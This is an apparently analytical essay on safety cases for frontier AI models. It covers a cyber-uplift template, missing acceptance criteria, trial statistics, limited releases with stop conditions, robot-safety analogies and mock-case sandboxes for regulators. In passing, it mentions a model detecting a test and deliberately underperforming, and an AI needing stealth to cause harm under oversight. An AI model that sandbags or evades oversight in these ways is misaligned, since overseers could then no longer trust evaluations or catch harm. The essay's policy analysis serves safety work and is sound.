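Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a fairly small model and claims that it does not materially help unskilled people mount serious cyberattacks. (OpenAI could not have claimed this for Astra, which it placed in its own top tier for cyberattacks.) *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to break down such a claim.

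The safety case begins with a "technical non-expert" who wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The danger is that the model lets this person perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer tests for this with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find text hidden in a practice system. The table gives a simplified version of the case.

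| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Missing criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk | Familiar and new kinds of attack together cover every possibility | The claims below | How many extra attacks are tolerable |
| The model does not lift a non-expert to apprentice level | A model that cannot help with the easiest serious attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones | Expert analysis of how attacks happen | How much help is "material" |
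| The exercises are a fair substitute for real attacks | They need the same skills | Trials with people of known ability | How closely scores must match real ability |
| The model's score is below an apprentice's | A low score means little practical help | Test results and an independent check | How far below, and with what confidence |
| The testers got the best out of the model | Further effort would have improved the score very little | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried | How much effort is enough |
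| The developer can deal with new kinds of attack | It will notice them and withdraw the model in time | Monitoring and a shutdown procedure | How fast it must act, and on what signs |

The first two gaps are in the risk criterion, and the others are mostly in the evidence criterion. Goemans and colleagues deliberately left the first gap for others to fill, because a decision about tolerable risk must also consider the model's benefits. Feakins and colleagues found that the template goes straight from the claim about new kinds of attack to the evidence, without an argument connecting them. That argument matters because a shutdown procedure is useless if nobody notices the attack.

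Without acceptance criteria, even a well-run trial is hard to interpret. Suppose a developer recruits 100 non-experts and gives half of them a search engine and the other half a search engine and the model. Five of the 50 with only the search engine complete an exercise, compared with nine of the 50 who also have the model. The success rate is higher with the model, at 18% rather than 10%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 5.5 percentage points to a rise of 21.5. The developer can report that it found no statistically significant effect, and a critic can reply that the model may have tripled the success rate. Both are right, and nobody has said which of these findings should determine whether the safety case is accepted.

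If "material" help meant a rise of 15 percentage points, and the success rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 190 people in each group to bring the whole interval below that limit. The developer would still have to show that volunteers try as hard as criminals do. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, for example by deliberately doing badly.

### Three ways to fill the gaps

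The developer could choose and defend its own threshold. For example, it might promise before the trial not to release the model unless it can show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate rises by less than 15 percentage points. Anyone with access to the results could then check whether the developer kept its promise.

The choice of 15 points remains open to challenge, partly because the harm depends on how many people use the model. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an unskilled would-be attacker, and the model raises such a person's chance of carrying out a serious attack from 0.1% to 0.3% a year. That means one extra attack every five years with a million users, but 20 a year with 100 million, even though the model and its test score are the same. The developer may also prefer exercises that its model does badly at, as Goemans and colleagues warn. An outside body could choose the exercises,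 but that would not settle how many attacks are too many.

Comparing a new model with existing tools seems to avoid that question. If non-experts do no better with the new model than with models they can already download for free, releasing it should add little risk. But *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 112 studies, points out that AI developers often compare their systems with people or software that were never formally certified. Showing that a system is no worse than these baselines is a poor defence if the baselines themselves are unsafe.

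The comparison can also drift. If each new model may be 10% more helpful to attackers than the best one already available, ten releases could make models about 2.6 times as helpful (1.1^10), even though no single release looked important. One company's careless release would also make every rival's safety case easier to write. A regulator could stop the drift by fixing the comparison to the tools available on a certain date. After a few years, though, developers would have to meet a limit that free models already exceeded.

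The third possibility is a limited release with stop conditions set in advance. The developer might sell the model to 10,000 customers for three months and promise to withdraw it if investigators confirm two cases of serious misuse or if the model scores above the threshold in an outside test. This produces evidence about real users, which no laboratory trial can provide.

A limited release without observed misuse is only weak evidence that a wider release would be safe. If none of 10,000 customers misuses a model, the developer can be 95% confident that the misuse rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Among 100 million customers, that would still allow up to about 30,000 to misuse it. Early customers may also be more trustworthy than later ones, and the developer counts only the misuse it notices. Goemans and colleagues add that harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it, and that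 companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot withdraw it.

A limited release still seems the best of the three for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because outsiders can see whether the company stopped when it had promised to. The developer could use a threshold to decide whether to begin the release and use what it learns to decide whether to expand it, though someone would still have to choose the numbers.

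### Testing the robot lessons

The methods that worked for robots depended on a narrow use, a physical setting and slow change, but a frontier model on general release has none of these.

The pond robot's designers avoided many hard questions by keeping it in one pond. A model's developer can't do the same, because customers will use the model for purposes that nobody listed. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk separately, and suggest developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications. Even a restriction to the developer's own staff can be vague. DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", but its reviewers could not tell whether this included all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Gmail.

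The York engineers reasonably reply that someone downstream can still set the bounds. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work beside people, which wants a frontier model to write some of its product code. RobotCorp knows what its robots do, who works near them and which engineers will check the code, so it can write a fairly specific safety case.

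But RobotCorp also needs to know how the model behaves, and only the developer can tell it much about that. Barrett and colleagues think customers would benefit from a component safety case, which covers only the model and could be used in the customers' own safety cases. Frontier developers do not supply these. A nuclear licensee also struggles to get information from its robot's supplier, but it can usually refuse to buy until the supplier provides the information. A small robotics firm has much less influence over a large AI company.

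Guards are harder to transfer. The pond robot's whiskers work because they register contact with an obstacle whatever the AI was doing. Help with a cyberattack has no such physical sign. A request for code that scans a network may come from a criminal or from the network's owner, so blocking the right requests requires judging the user's intentions. The developer will probably use another AI model for this, and will then need to show that the second model works.

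A simple guard can still help where the harm has to pass through a narrow channel. DeepMind's reviewers used two accidents caused by ordinary mistakes to show that an AI might not need much stealth to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. These accidents also show where a guard could go. If an automatic limit had stopped Knight's trading after five minutes, the firm would have lost about $50 million, assuming the losses built up evenly. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of those computers first, it might have crashed only 85,000.

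Both guards would work equally well if an AI had written the faulty software. But the companies using the software have to install them, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot rely on every customer to do so.

Basing a standard on humans is also risky. DeepMind assumed that human employees under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause it. Its reviewers found this argument to be little more than an analogy. AI systems work faster than people and can produce more than anyone has time to check.

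Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If two engineers each miss a dangerous flaw one time in 100, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it one time in 10,000. Two copies of a model with the same error rate might both miss it nearly one time in 100. So if a company plans to replace a whole team with copies of one model, it is not enough for the model to match a single human checker. Human performance is still a useful standard for narrow jobs with clear answers, such as finding defects in weld X-rays, as long as the other checks stay in place.

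Slow change is probably the hardest condition for developers to recreate. Lee and colleagues contrast aircraft software, which developers freeze after certification, with AI products built on another company's model. The model's owner may update it without warning, and the customer's safety case then describes a system that no longer exists. A customer can ask for a version that will not change, but the owner may not keep it available for long.

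The developer's own case can also expire. Suppose its model scores 25 on the cyber exercises, the limit is 40, and better tools and prompts add two points a month. The argument fails after seven and a half months even if the model never changes, so a yearly review would come too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for expected improvements. DeepMind's reviewers wanted a developer to state how long its case is valid and what would end it sooner. They noted that developers are trying to improve several abilities that DeepMind's argument assumed its model lacked.

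### What safety engineers would keep

Safety engineers can fairly answer that their field offers much more than physical protections such as guards and ponds. Feakins and colleagues recommend that a developer keep a log of every hazard, what it did about each one, and who accepted the remaining risk. Keeping this log does not require understanding the inside of a neural network. It would also make it harder for a company to forget an awkward finding between one model and the next.

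Lee and colleagues propose linking a safety case's claims to current test results and monitoring so that it can keep up with rapid change. If the score in the cyber example rose from 25 to 35, the system could alert the developer to review the claim of inability. This would improve on a safety case that nobody reads after release, but the developer must still decide in advance what score triggers the alert.

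Feakins and colleagues also recommend the ALARP principle. To apply it, a developer would need a good estimate of how much each safeguard reduces the risk. Suppose extra monitoring would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people by one in a million. That prevents one expected death a year. If each death is valued at £2 million and multiplied by about ten, the highest factor John Locke suggested for risks to the public, the developer should be willing to pay up to £20 million a year. If the monitoring cuts the chance by one in 100,000 instead, the figure is £200 million, and nobody has evidence good enough to tell these two cases apart.

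The possibility of human extinction makes the calculation harder. Feakins and colleagues accept that even a negligible chance of it would make the severity appear infinite, but they think ALARP eases the problem. It is hard to see how, since no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss. Someone has to put a finite value on the harm, or set a limit on its probability, before anyone can use ALARP to decide when to stop reducing the risk.

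They acknowledge the larger difficulty, which is that frontier AI has few of the regulations and established standards from which engineers in other industries derive their safety requirements. Safety engineering methods would still help a developer find the gaps in its case and record how it dealt with them. That may be nearly enough for a company like RobotCorp, which can also draw on existing robot standards, but a developer releasing a model to the public would still lack the most important criteria.

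### A sandbox with mock safety cases

Developers and officials could work on the missing criteria together before they have a real decision to make, using ONR's sandboxes as a template. They would write a mock safety case for a fictional AI model, such as the small one in the cyber example, and argue about whether the case was good enough.

The organisers should begin with the acceptance criteria. Before seeing any results, each reviewer could write down how large a rise in non-experts' success rate they would accept, and with what confidence. If five reviewers chose limits of 5, 10, 10, 15 and 40 percentage points, the organisers would learn that a developer's chance of approval depends heavily on who reviews its case. They could then ask the reviewers who chose 5 and 40 to explain their limits.

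One team would then write the safety case, and another a counter-case arguing that the model is unsafe to release. DeepMind's reviewers wrote three counter-cases. In one, they argued that tests of the model alone could not justify its deployment, because the company's processes and organisation also affect safety. Feakins and colleagues are wary of the similar idea of reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, and point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. The DeepMind review is a good reason to try counter-cases anyway, at least in an exercise where nothing depends on the result. The organisers could also plant flaws in the mock case and count how many each team finds, much like the research Andrew Rae proposed in 2014.

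The DeepMind review took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, and they completed only one round of comments. They had little contact with DeepMind. With more contact, they could have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing, such as a description of the system and an analysis of how it could cause harm.

If a developer released six models a year and each needed three such rounds, the reviews would take 72 person-months, which is full-time work for six people. A government could afford that. Speed might be a bigger problem than cost, though the same six people could finish a round in about three weeks.

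In Britain, the AI Security Institute is the obvious body to run the exercise. In August 2024, it announced plans to collaborate on sketches of safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time, and its staff helped to write the cyber template. The institute called the template a proof of concept and said a full safety case would also need other arguments, including ones about the company's safety culture and staff training. Regulators such as ONR have much more experience of judging those matters, so the institute would benefit from inviting them.

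The European Commission's AI Office could run its own version, and has more power to act on what it learns. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies, which would let officials watch companies prepare real safety cases. The AI Office would need to keep these teams apart from the officials who decide on fines, for the same reason ONR separates its advisers from its assessors.

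A nuclear licensee joins a sandbox to learn whether ONR is likely to accept its robot. A frontier developer in Britain has less reason to take part, because nobody can refuse it permission. However, the AI Security Institute has no later decision to make, so it does not have to avoid prejudging a real application, as ONR does. It could tell a developer plainly that its evidence was too weak, and publish the advice.

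Developers could make the advice harder to ignore by promising to publish their response to each criticism, or to delay a release until they had answered the most serious ones. Companies that already invite outside assessors might agree to this, but those whose models most need scrutiny might refuse, and a sandbox can't compel them to make such promises.

The developers' greater expertise is a separate problem. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) warns that industries have often captured their regulators when the two were not separate enough, and recommends building up skills inside independent bodies. In a sandbox, the company's engineers may explain the model so well that everybody adopts their view of what could go wrong. DeepMind's reviewers recommend that outsiders list the ways a model could cause harm before they read the developer's list.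 Each reviewer should also do this alone before the group discusses it. Reviewers can then ask questions where the lists differ.

Expertise inside a company may also fail to reach the people who make the decision. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI can now help to produce a coherent safety case that nobody really understands. They propose that the executive responsible for a release show that he or she can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. In the cyber example, an assessor might ask what the company would expect its monitoring to show if the model were helping criminals after all. They have devised such tests but not yet tried them on decision-makers, and a sandbox would be an easy place to start.

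Governments could later move from mock cases to real ones. Buhl and colleagues suggest a law that would require developers to submit safety cases without giving the regulator power to block releases. The regulator would only comment on the cases at first, and could gain the power to decide once it had enough skilled staff and a better idea of what to ask for. This would avoid giving a veto to a regulator that barely understands the technology. Until then, though, a developer could release a model despite the regulator's objections.
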